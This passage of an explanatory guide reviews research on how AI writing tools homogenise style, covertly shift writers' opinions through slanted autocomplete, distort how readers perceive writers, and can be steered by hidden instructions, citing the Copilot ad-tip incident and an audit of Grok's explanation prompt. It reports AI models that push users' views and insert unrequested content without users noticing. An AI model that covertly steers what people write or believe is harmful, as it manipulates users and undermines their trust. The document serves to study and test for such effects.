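Asking a model to preserve the author's voice helps only partly. In van Nuenen's experiment, the variance between writers still fell, and in one case the request seemed to make the homogenisation worse.

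Making a model pick words more randomly is no easy solution either. Wenger and Kenett, whose study Dolan describes, tried this with chatbots on creativity tests and got nonsense. They also compared 22 chatbots with 102 people and found that the chatbots' answers were much more alike, so having writers use different models may restore less variety than hoped. Models do overuse somewhat different words, though. When Juzek ranked words by how much each model overused them, the lists for GPT and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.46.

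Giving the tool more context about the writer looks more promising, but there is little direct evidence that it works. When Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-4o before their experiment, it gave Indian suggestions if the text so far had an Indian setting and Western ones otherwise. An assistant that had read a writer's earlier emails might therefore make first suggestions closer to what she would say. It could also copy her habits too heavily, so a developer would need to test whether she recognised the result as hers.

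### Testing a tool on many writers

Testing a particular tool requires drafts by many people on the same task, because differences in topic would otherwise hide differences in style. The tester runs the tool on all the drafts and compares the variance before and after on several measures, including some unrelated to complexity, such as pronoun use. A human copy editor should edit the same drafts for comparison. If the editor reduces the variance by 20% and the tool by 25%, the tool makes the writers sound only slightly more alike than ordinary copyediting does.

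The sample has to be much larger than four nurses. If scores follow a bell curve, the standard error of a variance is about √(2/(n − 1)) of the variance, where n is the number of writers, or 32% for 20 writers and 10% for 200. Scores from real texts may not follow a bell curve, which can make the estimate less precise. Even with 1,000 Reddit stories, the 95% confidence interval for the fall of about 50% with Llama 3 ran from roughly 22% to 57%.

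The tester should also check whose writing changed. If the least readable drafts improved and the rest stayed the same, the tool has mostly helped people. If the most distinctive writers moved furthest towards the average, the tool is removing their style, and the company should at least let them turn that off.

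## Testing whether suggestions change the writer's own opinions

Stance tests compare a text with what the writer believes, so they rely on the tool not changing those beliefs. If autocomplete suggestions change the nurse's mind while she is typing, her finished email will match her new opinion, and a tester who asks for that opinion afterwards will find nothing wrong. To detect this influence, the tester needs a comparison group of people who wrote about the same issue without the tool.

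In the usual experiment, people write a short text on a debatable question. Some of them, chosen at random, get an autocomplete with hidden instructions to favour one side, while others write without a tool. Everyone then answers a survey that includes the question they wrote about. Random assignment should give the groups similar opinions on average at the start, so a clear difference in their survey answers is evidence that the suggestions caused it.

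### The first large test

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, ran this experiment with 1,506 people in the United States. Each wrote at least five sentences in reply to a mock Reddit post asking whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without an assistant, a third with one set to argue that social media is good, and a third with one set to argue that it is bad. When a writer paused, GPT-3 suggested a continuation in grey, which she could accept one word at a time.

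When a writer argued strongly against the side the model was meant to support, its suggestions followed her view despite a hidden instruction at the start of the text, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before her latest sentence. With both in place, 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended side, compared with 62% of its completions of sentences the writer had begun.

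A separate group of 500 judges labelled the opinion in each sentence. Without an assistant, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good and 38% that it is bad. People with the favourable assistant were reported to be 2.04 times as likely to argue that it is good, and the critical assistant had almost the same effect in the other direction. Both effects were estimated with a logistic regression, so 2.04 is probably a ratio of odds. If so, the share of favourable sentences rose from 28% to about 44%, not to 57% (2.04 times 28%).

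The survey answers moved less than the writing did. Of the people who wrote alone, 35% said social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had the favourable assistant. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19, both small effects. Because these shifts were in opposite directions, the cause must be what the assistants suggested and not just the experience of writing with a tool.

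Paid participants might accept suggestions just to finish sooner, and haste does explain part of the change in the writing. The shift in expressed opinion was almost twice as large among people who finished in under 160 seconds as among those who took four to six minutes. But most people still did much of the writing themselves. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and only 11.5% came entirely from the model.

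Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those whose view the assistant supported, and 30% of those whose view it contradicted, said its suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable. About 14% guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions, so not many can have adjusted their answers to please the researchers.

The researchers didn't ask for opinions before the writing task because people might then have felt committed to their answers. Instead, they asked people after the task what they had believed before it, and even these recollections leaned slightly towards the assistant's side. A tester therefore can't reconstruct a writer's original opinion by asking her afterwards.

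### Recording opinions in advance

A larger study by several of the same researchers did record opinions in advance. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments with a total of 2,582 participants and published the study in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments.

In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, some used a GPT-3.5 autocomplete that favoured testing and suggested about 24 words at a time, and some read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, the autocomplete group's attitudes ended up nearly half a point more favourable to testing than those of people who wrote alone.

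The autocomplete also had a stronger effect than the list, which suggests the arguments alone don't explain the shift. The comparison is imperfect because people may pay less attention to a list they read once than to suggestions that keep appearing as they type.

Around 30% of the people with the autocomplete accepted none of its words, and their attitudes shifted too, so acceptance logs are a poor measure of influence. These people chose to refuse the suggestions and may have differed from the others from the start. But Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who refused were probably less sympathetic to testing to begin with, and the comparison would understate the shift.

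The second experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied liberal suggestions on some topics and conservative ones on others. People who received suggestions shifted from their earlier opinions towards the position in those suggestions, while the control group didn't shift. This makes it much less likely that the 2023 result was limited to social media, a topic on which many people have no firm view.

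According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of the people who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

### Judging a suggestion instead of recalling an idea

Bhat and colleagues studied what happens during the writing. They sat with 19 people, watched replays of their writing sessions, and asked what each had been thinking as suggestions appeared. They also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, 829 of them with an assistant. This reanalysis isn't independent evidence that opinions shift, because it uses data from the earlier experiment.

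People writing alone usually start by searching their memories for experiences and reasons. In these sessions, a suggestion appeared after the writer paused for a second or two, often before she had finished searching. She then stopped working out what she thought about social media and read the suggestion to decide whether she agreed with it. One participant said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

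Many writers accepted a suggested sentence if it was well written and didn't contradict them, then added an example from their own lives. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news and harassment because "they weren't wrong". Others rejected a suggestion but spent their next sentences arguing against it, so it still influenced what they wrote about.

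The timing data fit this account. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds per session. If the control group had seen suggestions after pauses of the same length, the suggestions would have been on screen for only 72 seconds. The researchers infer that writers spent at least 37 seconds evaluating suggestions.

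Bhat and colleagues sorted the suggestions and essays into 20 topics to see which ideas carried over. Addiction and distraction, for example, made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text its users submitted. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in the essay by 3.97. When the researchers counted only words that people had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. For a topic that 20% of writers would have raised anyway, that increases the share to about 29%.

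This last figure is weaker evidence than it looks because autocomplete continues what the writer has begun. Someone who has started writing about addiction will get suggestions about addiction, so the topic would appear in her own words even if the suggestions had no influence. The comparison between groups avoids this problem because the assistants were assigned at random. It shows that people with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to harms than people who wrote alone, but that count includes the suggested text they accepted. The interviews provide the best evidence that suggestions also affected what people typed themselves.

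Suppose the nurse types "The new policy" and pauses, and the tool offers "gives staff more flexibility". She disagrees, deletes it and writes two sentences on why night staff have less flexibility than before. Her stance hasn't changed and she wrote every word herself, but she may never get to her original point, that the rota comes out too late. A stance test would not detect this change of subject.

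These findings don't establish why attitudes change. Dolan quotes Williams-Ceci on three possible explanations. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, infer their opinions from it, or find the suggested arguments easier to recall when they answer the survey. The last explanation seems to best fit the people who accepted no suggestions, though they may also have written similar arguments in their own words. If it is right, the shift could fade quickly.

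### Why warnings didn't help

In the second 2026 experiment, the researchers told some people that the assistant was biased, either before they wrote or straight afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in their opinions. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, the senior author, as saying "nothing helped".

The result surprised the researchers because similar warnings had protected people against misinformation. One possible reason is that misinformation contains false claims, which a warned reader can look for and reject. But every sentence a one-sided assistant suggests can be true. The nurse could then check each one, find nothing false, and still have seen only half the arguments. A warning before she writes doesn't give her the missing arguments, and a warning afterwards comes when she has already thought through the tool's arguments.

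The warning's wording may matter too. Science News compares the message to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which gives a writer very little to act on. A more specific notice, such as "this assistant favours the new rota", would be a fairer test of whether warnings work.

Williams-Ceci suspects that a warning has to appear alongside the suggestions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) provides some support for this. It tested an interface that disclosed manipulation by a chatbot trying to change people's beliefs. Beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 in the chatbot's direction without the interface and 3.3 points with it. But a similar interface might have nothing to disclose for an autocomplete that offers "gives staff more flexibility", because it uses none of the recognisable tactics that a chatbot trying to persuade someone may use.

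### Single words and stereotypes

*When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024) tested whether the single words a phone keyboard suggests can influence content, as longer suggestions that supply whole arguments can. In the study, 414 people wrote seven short stories on a phone, and 340 of these people had a keyboard that offered up to three choices for the next word. For each story, hidden instructions made the suggestions either follow a gender stereotype or go against it. The table shows the number of male characters people wrote per female character.

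| Character | No suggestions | Suggestions of a man | Suggestions of a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Detective | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |

When the keyboard suggested women, people were much more likely to write about a woman, but men still outnumbered women in all three stories. Suggestions of men had no statistically significant effect, perhaps because most people were going to write about a man anyway. Removing a model's bias therefore won't necessarily remove it from the text. About 26% of American detectives are women, and Baumler and Daumé estimate that a keyboard would have to suggest a woman 52% of the time for the stories to match that share.

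The experiment measured only the stories, so it can't show that anyone's view of women changed. It shows that very short suggestions can change what a text says, and the European Commission leaves such suggestions out of its marking rule.

Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, found a similar effect with a chat assistant. They asked 123 students to write a career plan for a fictional graduate, whose profile was the same except for name and pronouns, and measured the share of sentences that described the graduate as independent or driven. Among students who wrote without AI, this share was about 12 percentage points higher for men. An assistant with hidden instructions to follow stereotypes widened the gap to 24 points, entirely by reducing such language about women. With an assistant told to ignore gender, the gap was 3 points, too small to distinguish from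 chance.

*Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (Liu, Lee and Bai, 2026) provides evidence that suggestions can affect a decision. In the experiment, 672 people used an autocomplete while assessing two equally qualified candidates, Jennifer and John. When it suggested words such as "confident" and "analytical" for Jennifer, people rated her as more competent, and the gap between the salaries they proposed for the two disappeared. But they were also less keen to work with her, and their choice of whom to hire didn't change significantly.

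Many people would welcome the equal salaries, but the method was the same as in the other experiments, and participants were largely unaware of it. The result also doesn't prove that they changed their minds about Jennifer. When they rated the candidates, their own written assessments were at the top of the page and the résumés were no longer visible, so they may have relied on notes that the tool had helped to write. Managers often do the same with real assessments, so biased suggestions could affect someone's pay without changing anybody's beliefs.

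### Later suggestions, fewer suggestions and the writer's own voice

If suggestions do harm by arriving too early, the obvious remedy is to delay them. Bhat and colleagues propose that a tool should complete a sentence at the cursor only when the writer's direction is already clear. Suggestions that could change the topic or stance would appear less often and in a sidebar. They also propose offering several alternatives, because a single polished sentence tends to become the default. These ideas are sensible given the interviews, but the researchers haven't tested them.

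Another option is to show suggestions only on request. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) evaluated a tool that worked this way. Writers felt some ownership of their text, but less than when they wrote unaided. That is weak evidence about opinions, and the hiring experiment gives reason to doubt that this option protects them. Participants in that experiment saw a suggestion only when they pressed a key, and their judgements still shifted. However, they had to press it at least eight times, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people ask for help only when they are stuck.

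Suggestions in the writer's own voice have a similar problem. Bhat and colleagues cite earlier work in which such suggestions made people feel more in control. But the people they interviewed already felt in control while the assistant was changing what they wrote about. The nurse may find it harder to notice a slanted sentence that sounds like her than one that sounds like a press release. A developer who adds this feature should therefore measure changes in writers' opinions as well as their satisfaction.

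Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. Nobody has tested whether this habit reduces the shift in attitudes, but it directly addresses the interruption found in the interviews and is easy to try.

### From biased assistants to ordinary ones

The researchers deliberately made their assistants one-sided to test whether influence was possible at all. The stance tests found that ordinary models also lean towards one side on some issues, but usually much less. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the assistant's full sentences supported its side and at most 6% opposed it, a gap of about 80 points. Suppose an ordinary tool favours one side in 55% of its suggestions and the other in 45%, a gap of 10 points. If influence is proportional to the gap, the ten-point rise in the share of people who called social media good would shrink to about 1.25 points.

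Nobody has checked whether the relationship is proportional, and doing so would be expensive. An experiment would need around 23,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift that small, and Jakesch and colleagues had about 500. A company with millions of users could run an experiment that large, but few universities could.

Ordinary tools might also have a different kind of effect on opinions. GPT-3 tended to follow the writer's own argument until the researchers stopped it, so an ordinary autocomplete may mostly give people more reasons for what they already think. That could strengthen opinions on both sides without changing the average opinion.

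How long the shift lasts is unknown. Both studies surveyed people soon after they wrote, with other questions in between. Jakesch and colleagues thought the change in their participants was probably temporary and no greater than the effect of ordinary advertising. They also noted that their participants used the assistant once, whereas people use real ones every day. Repeated small shifts might add up, or people might learn to ignore the suggestions.

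The results also apply mainly to tools that suggest text while someone is writing. Someone who presses "improve" on a finished draft has already worked out what she thinks, so the tool interrupts less of her thinking. She might still adopt the rewrite's version of her opinion after reading it, but these experiments didn't test that.

Testers can first check whether the suggestions favor one side, which requires no participants. They can give the tool a thousand neutral openings, such as "I think the new policy", and count how many continuations take each side. Counting topics also helps, because a tool could suggest "fair" and "unfair" equally often but never raise a topic such as the rota.

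If the tool's suggestions do favor one side, the next step is an experiment that records participants' opinions several weeks before they write. The tester should compare everyone who had the tool, including those who accepted no suggestions, with everyone who didn't have it, and report how many people moved in each direction as well as the average change. Asking the same question again a month later would show whether any change had lasted.

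## Testing how readers see the writer

A writing tool can preserve someone's opinions and still give readers the wrong impression of her. When the nurse's manager reads her email, he forms a view of the policy and also of how sure, angry and well informed she is. A perceptual distortion is a systematic difference in how readers see the same writer with and without AI assistance. To measure it, a tester needs two texts by the same person on the same subject, one written with AI assistance and one without, and readers who don't know that AI was involved.

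*Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies built on this idea. The same research has appeared under the title mentioned earlier, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*.

### Two paragraphs by the same person

In the main study, 1,501 UK adults gave their views on three political propositions each, drawn from a pool of 100 that covered subjects such as healthcare, immigration and climate policy. For each proposition, the writer worked through five steps:

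1. Rate her agreement from 0 to 100.
2. List at least two reasons as bullet points.
3. Write a paragraph of at least 100 words.
4. Receive an AI paragraph based on just one of those three inputs, and edit it until it reflected her opinion.
5. Choose which paragraph she would rather use to explain her opinion to someone.

The AI was Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o. A separate group of 10,017 readers then rated the paragraphs on 29 attributes, about ten readers to a paragraph. Nobody told them that AI might be involved. The main comparison leaves out the 16% of cases in which the writer preferred her own paragraph, since she would presumably not have sent the AI's.

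AI assistance changed readers' impressions on all 29 attributes. On scales from 0 to 100, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme in their political opinions, 7.8 points more confident, roughly nine points more hopeful and 3.7 points less angry. Their paragraphs seemed 23.4 points more informative. Estimates differ slightly between versions of the paper, one of which gives 4.3 for extremity and 22.7 for informativeness.

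Readers also guessed the writers' backgrounds. When they read the AI version of a paragraph instead of the writer's own, the odds that they guessed a higher level of education were 5.3 times as high. The odds were 4.4 times as high for a higher income and 4.1 times as high for being a native English speaker. If 70% of readers took a writer for a native speaker from her own paragraph, about 91% would from the AI version.

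A change in readers' impressions could make them more or less accurate, so Röttger and colleagues also compared the impressions with what the writers had said about themselves, for example about their confidence. They found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate.

The impressions also became more alike, with their spread falling on 22 of the 29 attributes. For confidence, the standard deviation fell from 24.1 to 20.5, a 28% fall in variance. Some of this may be a ceiling effect, because scores that rise towards 100 have less room to differ.

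### Drafting distorts more than editing

Two thirds of the AI paragraphs began from a rating or bullet points, so the averages above describe drafting more than editing. The table separates the two. "Average distortion" is the average size of the shift, ignoring direction, across the 20 attributes with a 0–100 scale.

| What the AI received | What it had to do | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|
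| The writer's rating alone | Write a paragraph | 10.5 |
| Her bullet points | Write a paragraph | 10.2 |
| Her full paragraph | "Improve" it | 6.0 |
| Her full paragraph | "Rewrite" it | 4.8 |

Bullet points were hardly better than a bare number. This is surprising, because a model given only a number has to make up every reason in the paragraph. Perhaps readers' impressions depend less on which reasons a paragraph gives than on their wording, which comes from the model in both cases.

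Starting with a full draft cut the distortion by roughly half, which helps the nurse, who always starts with one. But 6.0 points is still a lot for a button that is only supposed to improve the text. The instruction "improve" also caused more distortion than "rewrite", although a user might expect the opposite, so a company should test the exact wording behind each of its buttons.

The three models' average distortions differed by no more than about 0.1 points. The study didn't test asking for grammar corrections alone, and it had no human editors for comparison. A good human editor would probably also make a writer seem clearer and better educated, but nobody knows by how much.

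### Anger that readers can't recover

*LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (Chen and Chen, 2026) used trained models as readers to test whether a tool makes every writer seem less angry by the same amount or makes furious and mildly annoyed writers sound the same. If every writer seemed four points less angry, a reader who knew this could add the four points back, but if the writers all sounded the same, no reader could tell them apart.

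The researchers took messages that people had already rated for hostility, politeness, distress and other qualities, and asked four small open models to polish each one and keep its meaning. One model turned "some drunk moron will start another one soon" into "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". They then checked how closely a reader model's judgments of the polished messages followed the human ratings of the originals.

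After Llama 3.1 8B polished the messages, replacing 36% of the text, the reader kept 42% of its ability to rank them by hostility and 67% of its ability to rank them by politeness. It could still identify the topic almost as well as before. Retraining the reader on polished text recovered 39% of the loss on hostility, so most of that loss was of the second kind. Telling an LLM reader that the message had been polished recovered 6%.

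Qwen3-14B, which changed only 10% of the text, preserved at least 94% of every such signal. The damage seems to come from heavy rewriting, which a tool can avoid. The test also has an odd standard of truth, because it relies on human ratings of how hostile a message sounded to others, and the sender may have felt differently.

Many senders would be glad to lose the hostility. The nurse who typed a message at the end of a bad shift might be grateful the next morning. But losing it makes it harder for someone reading fifty complaints to tell which colleague is close to quitting. Chen and Chen ran a simulation in which half the senders polished their messages. Among the most hostile tenth of senders, a program designed to find them identified 73% of those who had written unaided and 6% of those who had polished.

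### Does the writer's approval protect her?

Röttger and colleagues included an obvious safeguard in their experiment by letting writers check and edit the text before anyone else saw it. Writers edited only 23% of the paragraphs, and most of their changes were minor.

Writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, even though they had already written theirs and would have saved no effort by choosing the AI's. In about half of those cases, or a third of all cases, they said the AI paragraph reflected their opinion better.

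But the same people objected to some of what the AI had done. They rated how acceptable they found various changes on a scale from 0 to 100, giving an average of 81 to seeming clearer and 73 to seeming more informative, but only 35 to seeming more politically extreme. They generally disliked the idea of AI changing how readers saw their emotions or background.

This may mean that a writer's approval is a weak check. She already knows what she thinks, so she reads her own meaning into a paragraph that a stranger understands differently. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* describes an experiment that also suggests this. Its 81 participants edited AI drafts of personal texts, such as apologies and condolence letters, and judged the results to be as much in their own style as texts they had written alone. A program that measures style scored the edited drafts as closer to the AI's writing than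 to the participants' own. The participants were paying attention, since they reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts.

The other reading is that writers accept a trade-off. They tended to find larger changes more acceptable, with a correlation of 0.67. A writer might reasonably accept seeming 4.5 points more extreme in order to seem 23.4 points more informative. The style experiment allows a similar reading, because the program may have measured features that its participants don't care about.

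The trade probably explains much of why people choose AI text, but it doesn't make their approval a good check. A writer can't weigh the trade unless she knows what she is giving up, and she can't see that by rereading her own email. The finding that AI made readers' impressions less accurate is also evidence against the idea that writers had simply found a better way to express themselves.

### Warnings and instructions

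Telling writers about the distortions might help if they don't already know about them. In the second study, 669 new writers followed the same procedure, but most had to acknowledge a pop-up notice before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing. Some notices mentioned unwelcome changes ("AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme"), some mentioned welcome ones, and some mentioned both.

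No notice reliably changed how often people edited or which paragraph they preferred, much as warnings failed with biased autocomplete. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain the preference for AI text. That conclusion is a little too strong, because only 150 to 190 writers saw each version of the notice, so the study could have missed a change of several percentage points. The notice also described what AI tends to do, so a writer could assume that her own paragraph was an exception. A better test would show each writer how strangers had rated her two paragraphs.

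The third study, with 769 new writers and 2,543 readers, tried to fix the model instead. It used only bullet points as input because the polarising effect (the tendency to make writers seem more extreme) had been strongest with them. Without any remedy, the effect was 7.4 points.

The researchers first tried to reduce the effect by adding 113 words to the prompt. These told the model that AI assistance makes writers seem more extreme, that most writers dislike this, and that it should not distort the writer's stance. The effect fell to 6.2 points, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance. Even if the drop was real, most of the effect remained.

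### Choosing among candidates

The second remedy worked better. Röttger and colleagues used the ratings from the main study to train two reward models, the kind of scoring model that developers use in preference training. One predicted the stance readers would see in an AI paragraph. The other predicted, from the writer's bullet points, the stance readers would have seen in her own paragraph.

The LLM then wrote ten candidate paragraphs, and the program picked the one whose predicted stance was about as far from the midpoint of the scale as the writer's own. It penalised candidates 0.688 per point for being too extreme and 0.448 per point for being too moderate, in proportion to the share of writers who objected to each fault.

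Suppose the proposition is that the new policy is fair to night staff, and the program predicts from the nurse's bullet points that readers would place her at 35 out of 100. That is 15 points from the midpoint of 50.

| Candidate's predicted stance | Distance from 50 | Compared with the nurse | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 10 too extreme | 6.9 |
| 42 | 8 | 7 too moderate | 3.1 |
| 33 | 17 | 2 too extreme | 1.4 |

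The program would choose the third. In the study, this method cut the polarising effect from 7.4 to 3.4 points, more than half.

However, the formula compares only distances from the midpoint, so it would give a paragraph at 67, which calls the policy fair, the same penalty as the one at 33. An LLM working from the nurse's bullet points would probably rarely write such a paragraph, but a developer who copies the method should compare the two stances directly.

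The predictions also missed readers' actual ratings by an average of about 6 points for AI paragraphs and 9 points for the writers' own, which is about as large as the 7.4-point distortion the method was meant to reduce. Errors in opposite directions cancel out over hundreds of writers, so the method can improve the average while leaving some writers worse off.

And writers liked the results less. The share who preferred the AI paragraph to their own fell from 58.9% to 48.8%.

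### Why the unwanted changes come with the wanted ones

Choosing the less extreme candidates also reduced some of the benefits writers valued. The boosts to apparent confidence and to clarity each shrank by 27%, and the boost to apparent knowledge shrank by 17%.

The nurse's sentence shows how this can happen. "The new policy is unfair to night staff" sounds clearer, more confident and more extreme than what she typed, and the same deletions cause all three effects. A program that favours versions with "I don't think" and "at least not yet" makes her sound less extreme but also makes the sentence somewhat less crisp.

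The ratings fit this explanation. Writers who seemed more extreme also tended to seem more confident (a correlation of 0.60), clearer (0.52) and, less strongly, more knowledgeable (0.28). The more strongly an attribute correlated with extremity, the more the remedy reduced the AI's effect on it.

Röttger and colleagues suspect that this conflict may be hard to resolve fully, and point out that developers have little incentive to offer a more faithful tool that people like less. The point about incentives is persuasive, but the evidence that the conflict is unavoidable is weaker. Readers rated 29 attributes of each text in one sitting, and a good overall impression can raise all the scores together. The program also selected candidates for stance alone. A program that selected for both clarity and moderation might do better, since a sentence like "The policy isn't fair to night staff yet"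 is clear enough and keeps the time limit.

### Trust and persuasion

The last two studies tested whether the changed impressions affect what readers do. In the first, 802 people played a trust game. Each read four paragraphs, two by people writing alone and two written with AI. For each paragraph, they received 20 pence to divide between themselves and its author. They were told that the author would get three times what they gave and could return some of it, so a reader who trusted the author had a reason to give more.

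Readers gave 1.56 pence more to authors who had used AI. The researchers had chosen half the pairs of paragraphs because AI had greatly changed readers' impressions, and half because it had changed them very little. The difference was 2.49 pence in the first half and 0.58 pence in the second. No author actually decided how much to return, so the game measured only how trustworthy people seemed.

The persuasion test used the same paragraphs with 7,996 new readers, who rated their agreement with each proposition before and after reading. AI paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the paragraph's position, on a 100-point scale, than the writers' own paragraphs did. The advantage was 2.87 points where distortion was high, with no detectable advantage where it was low.

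Röttger and colleagues suggest that these effects come specifically from AI assistance that distorts. But they selected the pairs by how much the ratings differed and didn't vary the distortion itself. The ratings in a pair can differ a lot because the writer's own paragraph was weak, and almost any competent rewrite of a weak paragraph would earn more trust and persuade more people. Their measure also counts welcome changes, such as making the paragraph more informative, as distortion.

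The amount of information in a message may well be what makes it persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive in conversation than champion debaters. Across the human and AI groups they compared, the number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. When they limited the AI to human speed and message length, its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared.

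The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well, and people were poor at telling which claims were false. If a writer lets a tool expand her bullet points, the added claims may persuade her manager, but she will have to answer for any that are wrong.

Such effects also fade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. If the 1.41-point advantage of an AI paragraph faded by the same proportion, about 0.2 points would be left.

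### When readers know about the AI

None of these readers knew that AI was involved. That is realistic for most email, but readers will sometimes know. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) asked 261 people in Japan to rate the writers of several texts, told them what share of each text AI had supposedly written or edited, and then asked them to rate the writers again.

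Ratings of trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability all fell, and they fell further as the stated share of AI rose. Trust, caring and likability fell most for personal messages, such as a letter to a friend in hospital. People who knew more about AI lowered their ratings less. The same people gave ratings before and after being told about the AI, which invites them to change their answers, so the drop may be smaller in ordinary life. Still, a writer who gained extra trust from an AI-assisted email could lose it if the reader found out.

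Learning that a writer used AI might hurt readers' opinion of her more than it makes her argument less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested policy messages with and without labels. Nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but labels had no significant effect on how much the messages changed people's views.

### Running the test on another tool

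Röttger and colleagues got their numbers from UK adults writing about politics for strangers, with 2025 models and nothing at stake. A nurse writing to a manager she sees every morning might edit far more carefully, and he already knows whether she is educated or quick-tempered. A political paragraph also has more room to sound extreme than a note about the rota. Newer models may distort less, but the results for three companies' models agreed closely, which suggests a shared cause, probably preference training.

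The method is easier to apply elsewhere than the numbers are. A tester can use the same drafts and readers as in the stance test described earlier, as long as each writer also says beforehand how confident and how annoyed she is, and the readers rate how confident and how annoyed she seems in both versions.

This test doesn't need thousands of readers. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 24 points, as they did for confidence, the difference between two averages of ten readers has a standard error of about 11 points. Averaged over 100 writers, the standard error falls to about 1.1, or somewhat more if the tool affects some writers more than others. A shift of 4.5 points should then be easy to see. The tester should report results for mild and fierce writers separately, to catch a tool that makes each group sound more like the other.

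## Checking for deliberate steering and effects across a network

Whoever writes a tool's hidden instructions, or trains the model behind it, can change what thousands of people send. Suppose the nurse's hospital adds the line "Keep messages about staffing positive and constructive" to its email assistant's instructions. Every complaint about night shifts then comes out slightly milder. A nurse who reads her rewritten email has no reason to be suspicious, since any rewrite will differ from the draft. The managers never see the drafts. The pattern shows up only in the average over many emails.

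An outsider with enough drafts can still detect a small average shift, though finding out why the tool causes it is harder. Suppose a tool moves stances by an average of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the individual shifts have a standard deviation of 0.2. About 800 drafts would give an 80% chance of detecting the shift, because (2.8 × 0.2/0.02)² = 784.

### Accident, choice and misuse

An unintended bias comes from a model's training. Most of the shifts Tsirtsis and colleagues measured in edited posts are probably of this kind. The hospital's extra line, by contrast, is a provider's choice, even if the person who wrote it only wanted politer emails.

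Users can also misuse a rewriter, for example by altering a colleague's complaint and passing it on as the original. The tool is then doing what its user wants, so a test of whether it is faithful to its users won't detect the misuse.

Even when a change is obvious, it can be hard to tell whether it was deliberate. In March 2026, a software team asked GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, to correct typos in a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. As heise online reported, Copilot corrected them and added a tip recommending Raycast, a productivity app, with a link. Thousands of other pull requests seemed to contain similar tips. After protests, GitHub switched the tips off. Microsoft told Windows Latest (2026) that they were a bug and that it had no plans to show ads on GitHub.

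The tip would have read the same whether it was a bug or an advertisement, so the text alone couldn't show which it was. The team could at least see that something had been added, whereas a rewrite that drops "at least not yet" doesn't show that anything is missing.

### One line in X's instructions

The clearest case of an instruction biasing a real product is X's "Explain this post" button, which has xAI's model Grok give background on someone else's post. The button doesn't change the post's wording, so this is evidence that instructions can control a product's output, but not an example of a steered rewriting tool.

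X publishes the instructions behind the button, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could reconstruct it. They took 78 old tweets about abortion that were still online, 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life, each from a different account. Grok explained each tweet five times, using three bullet points each time, which produced 1,170 claims. GPT-5.4 then labelled each claim as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral.

When the tweet was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported it and 10% opposed it. When it was pro-life, most supported it and 4% opposed it. The researchers estimated support bias, the share of claims backing pro-life tweets minus the share backing pro-choice tweets, at 0.24 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.38). Grok was also slightly more likely (by 0.04) to contradict a pro-choice tweet than a pro-life one.

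To find the cause, they removed each of the four guidelines in X's instructions in turn. One of them reads: "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective." ("Based" is approving internet slang for speaking your mind regardless of what others think.) This line accounted for 0.20 of the 0.24, and without it neither bias was statistically significant. The tweets were the same with and without the line, so a difference between the two sets of tweets can't easily explain the result.

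The line doesn't mention abortion, and X may never have checked how it affected explanations of abortion posts. On another topic, the line might favour the other side or neither side. X chose the wording, but the audit doesn't show that X intended this effect.

The audit also covers only one topic and tweets from around 2016. Its labels depend on a single LLM, whose instructions listed one of the five anti-abortion examples twice. The researchers sent X's published instructions to Grok through xAI's service for developers instead of using the button on X, so their result applies to the live feature only if X was running the same instructions and model.

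### Steering a rewriter

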